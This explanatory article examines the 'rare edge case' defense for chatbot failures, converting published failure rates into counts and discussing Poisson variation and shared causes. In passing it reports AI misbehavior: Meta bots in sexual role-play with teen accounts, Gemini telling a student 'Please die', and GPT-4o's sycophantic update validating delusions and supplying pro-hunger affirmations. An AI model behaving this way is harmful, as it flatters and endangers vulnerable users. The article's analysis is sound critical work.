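# When a company calls a chatbot failure a rare edge case: the arithmetic of rates and counts

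## What the "rare edge case" defense claims

When a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini gives dangerous advice, insults a user or sends sexual material to a child, its developer often replies that the output was a rare edge case. In engineering, an edge case is an unusual input or situation at the limits of what the designers planned for. The *rare-edge-case defense* is the argument that a chatbot failure deserves little blame or alarm because such failures are a tiny share of use. But a tiny share of a very large number can still be a large number. If people hold 300 million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in a million goes wrong, about 300 go wrong every day, or about 110,000 a year.

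Four terms keep the two descriptions apart. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, in a stated unit and period; here it is 300 million conversations a day. The *count* is the absolute number of failures in a stated period. The *rate* is failures divided by exposure, and it needs its unit every time, because one failure per million messages and one failure per million conversations are different claims. Multiplying the rate by the exposure gives the *expected count*, the average number of failures to expect:

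expected count = rate × exposure = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 300,000,000 = 300 a day

An expected 300 failures a day adds up to 109,500 over 365 days. The expected count is an average, so there might be 280 failures one day and 320 the next without any change in the chatbot.

### How much people use the chatbots

The 300 million is an assumed round number, used in the examples here and later. Published figures mostly count users, and occasionally messages. For ChatGPT, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed Bloomberg's account of an OpenAI press briefing. *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*, from Digital Trends, reported a daily prompt total that OpenAI had given to Axios. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, gathered figures for ChatGPT's rivals in October 2026, and *Globalny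 fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gave Google's count for August.

| Chatbot | Figure | Date | Counted by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion weekly users | December 2026 | OpenAI | IT之家 |
| ChatGPT | over 2.5 billion user messages a day | mid-2025 | OpenAI | Digital Trends |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly users | August 2026 | Google | TVN24 |
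| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly users | May 2025 | Meta | The News in Data |
| Claude | about 245 million monthly users | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) | The News in Data |
| Grok | 117 million monthly users | March 2026 | SpaceX, in a filing for its share sale | The News in Data |

The rows are not directly comparable. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks, so it is higher than a weekly count of the same product. Outside estimates can also differ widely from a company's own number. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, estimated 662 million. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, and Sensor Tower's estimate is more than four times the 56 million that PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, cited from U.S. News for the second quarter of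 2026. Multiplying a failure rate by a user figure that is four times too high makes the expected number of failures four times too high as well.

The message count is old, and PYMNTS was still relying on it in 2026. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from United Nations University, summarized an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI that reported the same daily total for more than 700 million weekly users, or roughly 25 messages per user per week. If 1.2 billion people write at the same pace, ChatGPT now receives about 4.3 billion messages a day, though the newer users may well write less. With 300 million conversations a day, that volume would mean about 14 user messages per conversation, compared with about 8 at the mid-2025 volume. Both averages are believable. If real conversations are shorter, there are more than 300 million of them a day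 and the counts in the examples are too low.

Exposure also grows. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to IT之家's table of OpenAI's announcements, so a failure that kept the same weekly rate per user since then would now happen about twelve times as often. New features add their own exposures. IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) that Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT generates 1.5 billion images a week. A rate of unacceptable images would have to use that figure as its exposure.

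### Companies that have made the reply

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model and shown with search results, to everyone in the United States. People soon shared odd ones on social media, including answers about eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. AI Overviews are not a chatbot, as Google insisted, but its reply took the form of the "rare edge case" defense. In that reply, *AI Overviews*, Google said that content policy violations, meaning content that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, occurred in fewer than one in every 7 million distinct searches that displayed an overview. Google gave no rate for answers that were merely wrong, but wrote that its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, another search feature that displays key information from web pages. It added that with billions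 of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities and errors."

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, had given a similar reply a year earlier about My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023), published six weeks after the launch, reported that "only 0.01% of My AI's responses were deemed non-conforming." The figure is a share of responses, and "non-conforming" is a broad category that covers any text with references to violence, illicit drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other subjects that Snapchat prohibits. Snap gave the figure while describing how people had misused the bot, and wrote that it had learned of much of this misuse from users trying to trick My AI into breaking its guidelines.

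Snap has also published usage figures for My AI. By June 2023, more than 150 million people had sent it over 10 billion messages, according to *Early Insights on My AI*. If the bot answered each message once and the rate stayed at 0.01%, the expected count is about a million non-conforming responses. The rate may have changed, because Snap measured it in the first weeks, after starting with paying subscribers, and most of the messages may have come later from a wider public. Snap's units are also inconsistent, since the announcement counts 10 billion messages but its footnotes count "10 billion total conversations." If the footnotes are right and each conversation held several responses, the expected count would be several million.

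In 2025 The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and with the chatbot characters that users build on Meta's platforms. Its article, *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reported that the bots would take part in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A Meta spokesman called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days, or one response in 5,000. The Journal's article does not include that figure. Other outlets, among them Dataconomy, in *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025), and EMARKETER, in *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, relayed it from a spokesperson's statement, so it warrants a little more caution than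 the figures that Google and Snap published themselves. By Meta's own count, some sexual content did reach real minors, which makes "hypothetical" a doubtful description, although the percentage does not show whether any of that content resembled the Journal's scenarios.

Companies sometimes make this defense without giving a rate. In November 2024 Gemini told a graduate student "Please die," and Google said this "appears to be an isolated incident specific to this conversation," as Tom's Guide reported in *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. Google's statement implies a count of one but doesn't include the number of conversations in which the failure could have occurred. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its model may misbehave "in some rare cases" when users show signs of suicidal thinking, and also estimated how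 many users and messages show such signs.

In October 2026, Digital Trends reported that OpenAI said its newer models followed safety policy in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI presented this as progress while facing lawsuits over harm that plaintiffs linked to its older GPT-4o model. The figure has a different exposure from the similar-looking rates from Google, Snap and Meta. Those rates describe *production traffic*, meaning real users' conversations with a released model (or, for Google, real searches), and most of that traffic is about nothing dangerous. OpenAI's test used simulated conversations about a dangerous subject, so the remaining 1% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails among its users at large.

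### The argument behind the statements

Put as an argument, the defense runs as follows:

1. The rate of the failure is small.
2. Failures at so small a rate are unavoidable, or at least tolerable.
3. So little blame or alarm is due.

None of the companies said how low a rate must be to count as rare. Google offered one in 7 million as reassurance, and Meta offered one in 5,000. These rates differ by a factor of 1,400, and they aren't directly comparable because Google's is a share of search queries and Meta's is a share of responses to minors.

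"Unavoidable" and "tolerable" are separate claims that need separate support. A failure is unavoidable if no available method could reasonably have removed it. Whether it is tolerable depends on weighing its harm against the system's benefits, and the kind of failure matters as much as the rate. A bad pizza recipe and an encouragement to suicide could occur equally often, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Google's remark about oddities at the scale of the web is a version of "unavoidable." It explains why some failures must occur by pointing to the same billions of queries that a critic would cite to show that the number of failures is large.

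"Rare" describes how often a failure happens, and "edge" describes the input that triggers it. Google, Snap and Meta each paired a small number with an unusual user: someone who types a nonsensical search, someone who tries to trick the bot, someone who spends hours pushing it into what Meta called "extreme use cases." But an unusual input and a rare failure don't always go together. According to Google, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. The question was rare, but its rarity does not establish how often the system would answer it badly once someone asked. A chatbot might also give a terrible answer to an ordinary question once in a million attempts, and users could not prevent that by avoiding unusual questions.

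"Little blame or alarm" is vague, too. A company that makes the reply may want its audience to draw any of five more definite conclusions:

- A typical user will not meet the failure.
- The failure harms few people.
- The product is safer than its rivals.
- The developer took due care.
- The failure reveals nothing systematic, meaning no underlying flaw that would go on producing others like it.

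These conclusions require different evidence, and the companies' statements tend to suggest different conclusions. Meta's "fringe" is mainly about the typical user. Snap described its reviews and guardrails at length, which bears on whether it took due care. Google's "isolated incident" suggests that nothing systematic was wrong with Gemini, but the company conceded that AI Overviews did have systematic problems, writing that it had found patterns in the bad answers and had made more than a dozen technical changes. In the same post, it came close to a comparison with rivals, writing that AI Overviews generally do not make things up in the ways that other language-model products might, but it gave no rates for either. None of the three production rates shows what share of people a failure harms, because Google divided by queries, and Snap and Meta divided by responses.

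## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

Google, Snap and Meta could each have divided their failures by something other than searches or responses and published a very different rate. Take the chatbot with 300 million conversations a day, one in a million of which goes wrong. Suppose that a conversation contains eight responses on average, that the same 100 million people each hold three conversations a day, and that a failed conversation contains one bad response. The 300 daily failures then produce all of these rates:

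| Divide by | Rate | Question | Whom the rate favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages (responses) | 1 in 8 million | How often does a single reply go wrong? | The developer, strongly |
| Conversations | 1 in 1 million | How often does a whole exchange go wrong? | The developer |
| Users per week | 1 in 48,000 | How many people meet the failure in a week? | Neither side clearly |
| Relevant conversations only | 1 in 29,000 | How well does the chatbot cope when the failure is possible? | The critic, usually |
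| Users per year | 1 in 900 | How likely is one person to meet the failure in a year? | The critic |

A developer who wants a small failure rate can divide by messages, because even a failed conversation contains mostly acceptable replies. A critic who wants a large one can report the share of users affected over a long period, because one bad reply in a year is enough to count a user as affected. Both rates are honest if reported with their units. The yearly risk to a user is of little use to an engineer comparing two versions of a model, but it may be the only figure a parent cares about.

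For many failures, the conversation is a better unit than the message, because a reply can be harmless alone but dangerous given what the user wrote earlier. Sometimes even a conversation is too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described risks that emerge across separate conversations, where one contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks ordinary by itself. An auditor who read the conversations one at a time could miss the failure.

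Counting conversations instead of messages also requires a rule for combining the results from individual messages. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) sometimes marked a conversation if their software flagged any message in it. They noted that this can bias long conversations toward false positives, since every extra message is another chance for a mistaken flag.

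### Counting only relevant conversations

In most conversations, a crisis-related failure cannot happen. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that self-expression is a relatively small share. For Claude, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations are "affective," meaning that people seek things like emotional support, advice or companionship. If a failure can occur only in those 2.9%, its rate per relevant conversation is about 34 times its rate across all conversations (1 ÷ 0.029), which is how one in a million became one in 29,000 in the table.

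In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowered the overall rate considerably. The paper also reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. This figure isn't comparable with the 8%, which includes moderate cases and the other two kinds of distortion.

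An audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, shows how far the rate can move while the failures stay the same. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, sampled 20,000 real conversations and looked for users who brought up suicide or self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. (Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.) They found three such conversations, all about self-injury. Those three are:

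- 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations;
- 0.38% of the 800 that a language model flagged as possibly containing suicide or self-injury risk;
- 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed such a risk after Ash's separate safety classifier had missed it.

The 0.015% is the rate across all of Ash's traffic. The 0.38% is closer to a rate per relevant conversation, but clinicians found no such risk in 264 of the 800 conversations. Excluding those raises the rate to 0.56%. The 3.75% is how often the backup also failed, with the chatbot itself offering no resources after the classifier failed.

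People can dispute the numerator too. Stamatis and colleagues call the three conversations "edge cases." In one, the user typed only the letters "SH" in a final message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact a person but gave no hotline number. These details help show how serious the failures were, but relabeling the three conversations would bring the count to zero without changing anything Ash did.

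A critic can inflate the failure rate by counting too few conversations as relevant. If only the conversations that went wrong count, the rate is always 100%. Defining relevance by what the user wrote, before looking at how the chatbot answered, guards against this.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, both as a share of users and as a share of messages. Outlets including The Decoder and The Daily Aus, in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, converted the user shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

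| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages: also ideation) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The user shares are three to seven times as large as the message shares. Someone who sends 25 messages in a week, one of which shows signs of mania, counts as one flagged user, but only one of their 25 messages is flagged. At 25 messages a week, about the average in mid-2025, the psychosis figures imply between three and four flagged messages for each flagged user (25 × 0.01 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 3.6). So 0.01% of messages and 560,000 people are compatible figures, although a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression from a reader who saw only the other.

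The suicide figures are harder to compare because OpenAI used two criteria. It counted users who had a conversation with *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it used a broader criterion for messages, counting those with explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The user share would presumably be higher than 0.15% under the broader criterion. The Daily Aus blurred the two, first writing that 1.2 million users talk to the bot about suicidal ideation and later giving the narrower definition on which that number is based.

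OpenAI noted that some users show more than one type of risk, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 2.96 million, the sum of the rows. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions of people" send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. At 800 million users, those two groups add up to 2.4 million, so the phrase is accurate only if no more than 400,000 people belong to both. OpenAI did not publish the overlap.

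### People in distress are not bad answers

These numbers count people who showed possible signs of distress, however well ChatGPT answered them and whether or not it contributed to their condition. Many would have been in distress without it, and OpenAI's detector also flags some people who aren't in distress. The most common misreading is to treat the numbers as a count of ChatGPT's failures. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the 0.07% while discussing chatbots that had led vulnerable users to break with reality, so a quick reader could take it for the share of users this had happened to.

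A count of bad answers needs one more factor:

bad answers = messages showing signs of distress × share of those messages answered badly

OpenAI published an estimate for the first factor but only a relative change for the second. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent since the August version of its GPT-5 model. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages show suicidal signs, that is 1.25 million messages a day, and the two cases would leave about 44,000 or 4,400 bad answers a day. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Publishing the improvement without the starting rate is consistent with that warning.

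OpenAI's test scores can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The updated model complied with the desired behavior in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm and 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. But according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It would therefore be wrong to take 9% of 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT answers 108,000 suicidal users badly each week.

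The August model scored 27% on the mental health test. If that were its score in ordinary use, ChatGPT would have been failing in almost three-quarters of mental health conversations. Choosing cases that older models got wrong lowers those models' scores, so some of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from the selection. Ordinary conversations are probably easier than the test, which would put the real share of bad answers below 9%, but the test can't measure how far below.

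Other developers' tests have the same limitation. Anthropic reported three results for Claude Opus 4.5 on suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, in 86% of longer scenarios, and in 91% of cases where it took over partway through a real conversation with an older Claude model. The failure rate is therefore 1.4%, 14% or 9%, depending on the test. Anthropic wrote that the takeover test does not measure how well Claude responds from the start of a conversation.

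In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with single messages that contained everything needed to judge how urgently a person required care. In cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 35 of 430 trials, or 8.1%. This rate is per test emergency, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the total number of conversations. Even multiplying it by the number of real emergencies would assume that real users describe their situation as completely as the test messages did.

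Deciding what counts as a bad answer is also difficult. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so two careful graders could produce noticeably different failure counts from the same conversations.

OpenAI's later updates did not fill these gaps. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new figures for the share of users in distress. The May update on context reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again gave no starting rate. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The 99% that Digital Trends reported in October 2026 came from simulated conversations.

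Without newer shares, writers have combined the 2025 shares with 2026 user numbers. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. NPR cautioned that the user total might not be accurate but did not question whether the share still held. With 1.2 billion users, the same method gives 1.8 million. However, OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed. If the 400 million newer users show these signs half as often as the first 800 million, the total is 1.5 million. Until OpenAI publishes a new share, it is safest to give the old estimate with its date, about 1.2 million people a week in October 2025.

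### The risk to one user over time

A rate per conversation can be converted into the chance that one person meets the failure at least once. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one conversation and *n* the number of conversations. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

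risk to one user = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With one failure per million conversations and three conversations a day, *n* is 1,095 in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,095 ≈ 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

When *n* × *p* is far below 1, multiplying the two gives almost the same answer (here 0.001095). The multiplication becomes inaccurate as the product grows. At one failure per thousand conversations, it gives an impossible risk of 110%, while the formula gives 67%.

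Among 100 million users, one in 900 is about 110,000 people a year. But the calculation assumes that everyone has three conversations a day, that every conversation carries the same risk, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that *p* stays the same all year even though the developer keeps replacing the model.

Some people use chatbots much more than others. OpenAI reported that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Someone who has 30 conversations a day instead of three faces a yearly risk of about one in 92, even if each conversation is no riskier than anyone else's.

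The risk per conversation probably varies between users too. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and failures in emotional conversations may well concentrate among the same people. Suppose the overall rate is still one in a million conversations, but all the failures happen to one in every 10,000 users. Each of those users then faces a risk of one in 100 per conversation and should expect about 11 failures a year. The total is still about 110,000 failures, but they happen to 10,000 people, almost all of whom experience the failure repeatedly. Everyone else faces no risk, so the figure of one in 900 would be wrong for every user.

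### Errors to look for

Four mistakes account for much of the confusion in these figures, and each leaves a visible sign.

- The numerator and denominator are in different units. The sign is a rate "of messages" multiplied by a number of users. Multiplying OpenAI's 0.05% of messages by 800 million weekly users gives 400,000, which is not a number of people or of messages. Snap's inconsistent units for My AI invite this mistake.
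- Irrelevant traffic pads the denominator. The sign is a rate that falls while the count stays the same or rises. Suppose that software makes up 40% of a chatbot's conversations and produces none of the failures. If software use doubles, total traffic grows by 40% and the failure rate drops by 29%, although just as many people meet the failure as before.
- The definition has changed. The sign is a sudden jump between two periods, with a new method described in the small print. In the Ash audit, a language model checked every conversation four times. For September, Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as flagged if at least one check found possible suicide or self-injury risk, and for December only if at least three did. The number flagged fell from 576 to 224 per 10,000 conversations, and a reader who missed the new rule could conclude that such conversations had become less than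 half as common.
- The total counts one user many times. The sign is a yearly number of people that someone made by adding up weekly ones. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives 62 million, but a person who shows suicidal signs in ten different weeks appears in that total ten times. If the same people came back every week, the yearly number would be 1.2 million, and only if nobody ever came back would it be 62 million. Finding the true number requires a count of different users over the whole year.

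## Converting rates to counts and counts to rates

Once a rate and an exposure share a unit, converting between rates and counts takes one multiplication or one division. Multiplying the working example's 300 million conversations a day, or 109.5 billion a year, by different failure rates gives these expected counts:

| Failure rate per conversation | Expected count per day | Expected count per year |
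|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 109.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10.95 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 1.095 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 300 | 109,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | 10,950 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 | 1,095 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.3 | about 110 |

Failure counts scale with traffic, so a chatbot with 30 million conversations a day would have a tenth as many failures as one with 300 million at the same failure rate. At 300 million a day, the developer could expect less than one failure a year only if the rate were below one in 109.5 billion.

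Companies often publish percentages, and very small ones are easy to misread. Dividing 100 by the percentage converts it to "one in" form. Snap's 0.01% is one response in 10,000 (100 ÷ 0.01), but a hurried reader may take it for one in 100.

Dividing a count by the exposure over the same period gives a rate. If the developer finds 45 failures in March, and the chatbot held 9.3 billion conversations that month (31 days × 300 million), the rate is 45 ÷ 9.3 billion, or about one in 207 million. Someone who divided the month's failures by a single day's conversations would get one in 6.7 million, which is 31 times too high. Even the correct figure leaves out failures that the developer didn't find, and because 45 is a small count, chance could make the figure somewhat higher or lower than the true rate.

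### How much the count varies by chance

The *Poisson distribution* describes how far actual counts stray from the expected count. It applies when there are very many occasions for failure, each with the same tiny chance, and when one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Writing λ (the Greek letter lambda) for the expected count, the chance of exactly *k* failures is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

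Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *k*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k* (with 0! equal to 1). The standard deviation, a measure of how far counts typically fall from the average, is the square root of λ. With 300 failures expected a day, it is about 17, and roughly 95% of days will have between 266 and 334 failures. A drop from 300 one day to 280 the next is therefore no evidence that the chatbot has improved.

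Small counts vary much more relative to their size. At one failure per 100 million conversations, the expected count is three a day, but the formula gives a 5% chance of none and a 3% chance of seven or more. Over a year, that means about 18 days with no failures and about 12 with at least seven. Even if the chatbot hadn't changed, a critic could pick one of the bad days and report that failures had more than doubled, while the developer could point to a day without any.

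For *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−λ), the chance that nothing goes wrong. What remains is the chance that something does:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−λ)

This is the earlier formula for one user's risk in another form, because (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np) when *p* is tiny.

### What one authentic example proves

A reader can conclude little about the failure rate from one screenshot of a dreadful reply, even if the developer confirms that it is genuine. The chatbot in the working example holds 2.1 billion conversations a week, so a failure that occurs in one in a billion conversations has an expected weekly count of 2.1 and an 88% chance of happening at least once that week (1 − e^(−2.1) ≈ 0.88).

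Most users who get a bad reply never post it. The last column of the next table shows how many failures would become public if one in every thousand did.

| Failure rate per conversation | Expected count in a week | Chance of at least one | Chance that at least one becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 million | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,100 | practically 100% | 88% |
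| 1 in 1 billion | 2.1 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.21 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.021 | 2% | 0.002% |

An example of a failure is evidence for one rate over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that rate. If every failure became public, a screenshot of one would be equally likely at rates of one in a thousand and one in a million, and only 1.14 times as likely at one in a million as at one in a billion (1 ÷ 0.88). A reader who had thought one in a million and one in a billion equally plausible would move only from 50% to 53% in favor of one in a million.

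If only one failure in a thousand becomes public, the screenshot is much stronger evidence against a failure rate of one in a billion, because it is roughly 420 times as likely to appear at a rate of one in a million as at one in a billion. It still barely helps distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand. The critic and the developer are usually arguing about that difference, which is between 300 failures a day and 300,000.

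The example is weak evidence because so many users were in a position to find it. A reporter who holds 200 ordinary conversations and meets the failure has learned far more. At one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure in 200 conversations is 18%, but at one in a million it is only 0.02%, about 900 times smaller. So it is worth asking how many conversations lie behind an example, including those in which nothing happened. (The reporter's conversations must also resemble ordinary use. If the reporter was trying to provoke the failure, the result says little about how often other users meet it.)

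In *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller described the general effect as the law of truly large numbers, under which any outrageous thing is likely to happen in a large enough sample. They calculated that if a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a population of 250 million can expect 250 a day and close to 100,000 a year (the passage is reproduced in *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*). The calculation for the chatbot differs only in the size of the population.

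*Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) quotes the example of a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The New York Times put the odds at one in 17 trillion. That is correct for a person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries, but the relevant figure is the chance that somebody, among the millions who buy tickets, wins twice. Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue University calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States was better than even within seven years, and better than one in 30 within four months, the time between the woman's two wins.

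People who are shocked by a screenshot often make the newspaper's mistake. They think about how unlikely such a reply would be in one conversation, but one of the week's 2.1 billion conversations had to be the worst. They also did not decide in advance what would shock them. If 50 different kinds of reply would each have caused an outcry, and each occurs in one in 10 billion conversations, then together they occur in one in 200 million, or once or twice a day.

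The law of truly large numbers shows that one bad reply is compatible with a very low failure rate, but the reply is just as compatible with a high one. A developer who wants to claim the low rate therefore has to measure it.

An example proves that the failure can happen, and it may show how bad the failure is. The "Please die" message to a graduate student showed that Gemini could produce such a sentence, whatever the rate. One example can be enough if the developer had said the failure was impossible, or if the harm is so serious that people would not accept it at any plausible rate.

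### When failures share a cause

The Poisson formula treats each conversation as a separate draw with a fixed chance of failure. But the conversations all run on one or a few models, so when the developer changes a model, the chance of failure can change in all of that model's conversations at once.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

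According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a change to its default personality reached a very large audience within two days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. In one case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relayed from Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI traced the sycophancy to how it had trained the update, although this reply alone could pass for an edge case because the user had set out to provoke it. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main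 reward that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call." The problem was sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, so more test conversations of the same kind would not have helped much.

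OpenAI's account doesn't include a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update, so the following rates are invented to show how a shared cause affects the arithmetic. Suppose the working example's chatbot fails once in 10 million conversations on 360 days of the year, but a bad update raises the rate to one in 10,000 on the other five.

- The ordinary days produce 10,800 failures (360 × 30).
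- The five bad days produce 150,000 (5 × 30,000), which is 93% of the year's total.
- The average is about 441 failures a day, or one in 680,000 conversations.

The expected count for the year, 160,800, is still correct, because multiplying an average rate by the exposure doesn't require the failures to be independent. But the spread predicted by the Poisson formula is far off. With an average of 441 failures a day, the formula puts about 95% of days between 400 and 482, and no day in this example is near that range. A developer who published a rate of one in 10 million, measured in an ordinary week, would be right about that week, but the rate for the whole year is almost 15 times as high.

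The calculated chance of at least one failure can be wrong too. If a failure occurs only when an update introduces a particular flaw, there might be a 1% chance of that happening during the year, with 300 failures to follow if it does. The expected count is then three (0.01 × 300), from which the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one failure, although the true chance is 1%. The 88% for a one-in-a-billion failure likewise assumes a steady rate and failures scattered among unrelated conversations.

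Daily counts can reveal a shared cause. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, so a variance many times the average means the failures come in clusters. If three failures are expected a day, 30 in one day is practically impossible by chance, and the developer should look for something that changed. The change may be in the users instead of the model. After the screenshots of AI Overviews spread, people began making searches that almost nobody had made before. Because users and models can both change, a published failure rate should come with the model version and the dates it covers.

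### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues is good practice because it includes both a rate from production traffic and a conversion to a count. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as having severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or presented fabricated information.

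The severe rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues converted it themselves:

0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

The 100 million is an assumed daily total for a chatbot, which the authors called conservative given ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. So the 76,000 is not a count for Claude. It isn't an estimate for ChatGPT either, because the authors expect rates to vary substantially between companies, whose models behave differently and attract different users.

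The study measured the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, whether or not it did. Anthropic wrote in its own summary that it could not directly confirm harm from snapshots of conversations. A headline saying that chatbots delude 76,000 people a day would be wrong because it would count people instead of conversations and report potential harm as actual harm.

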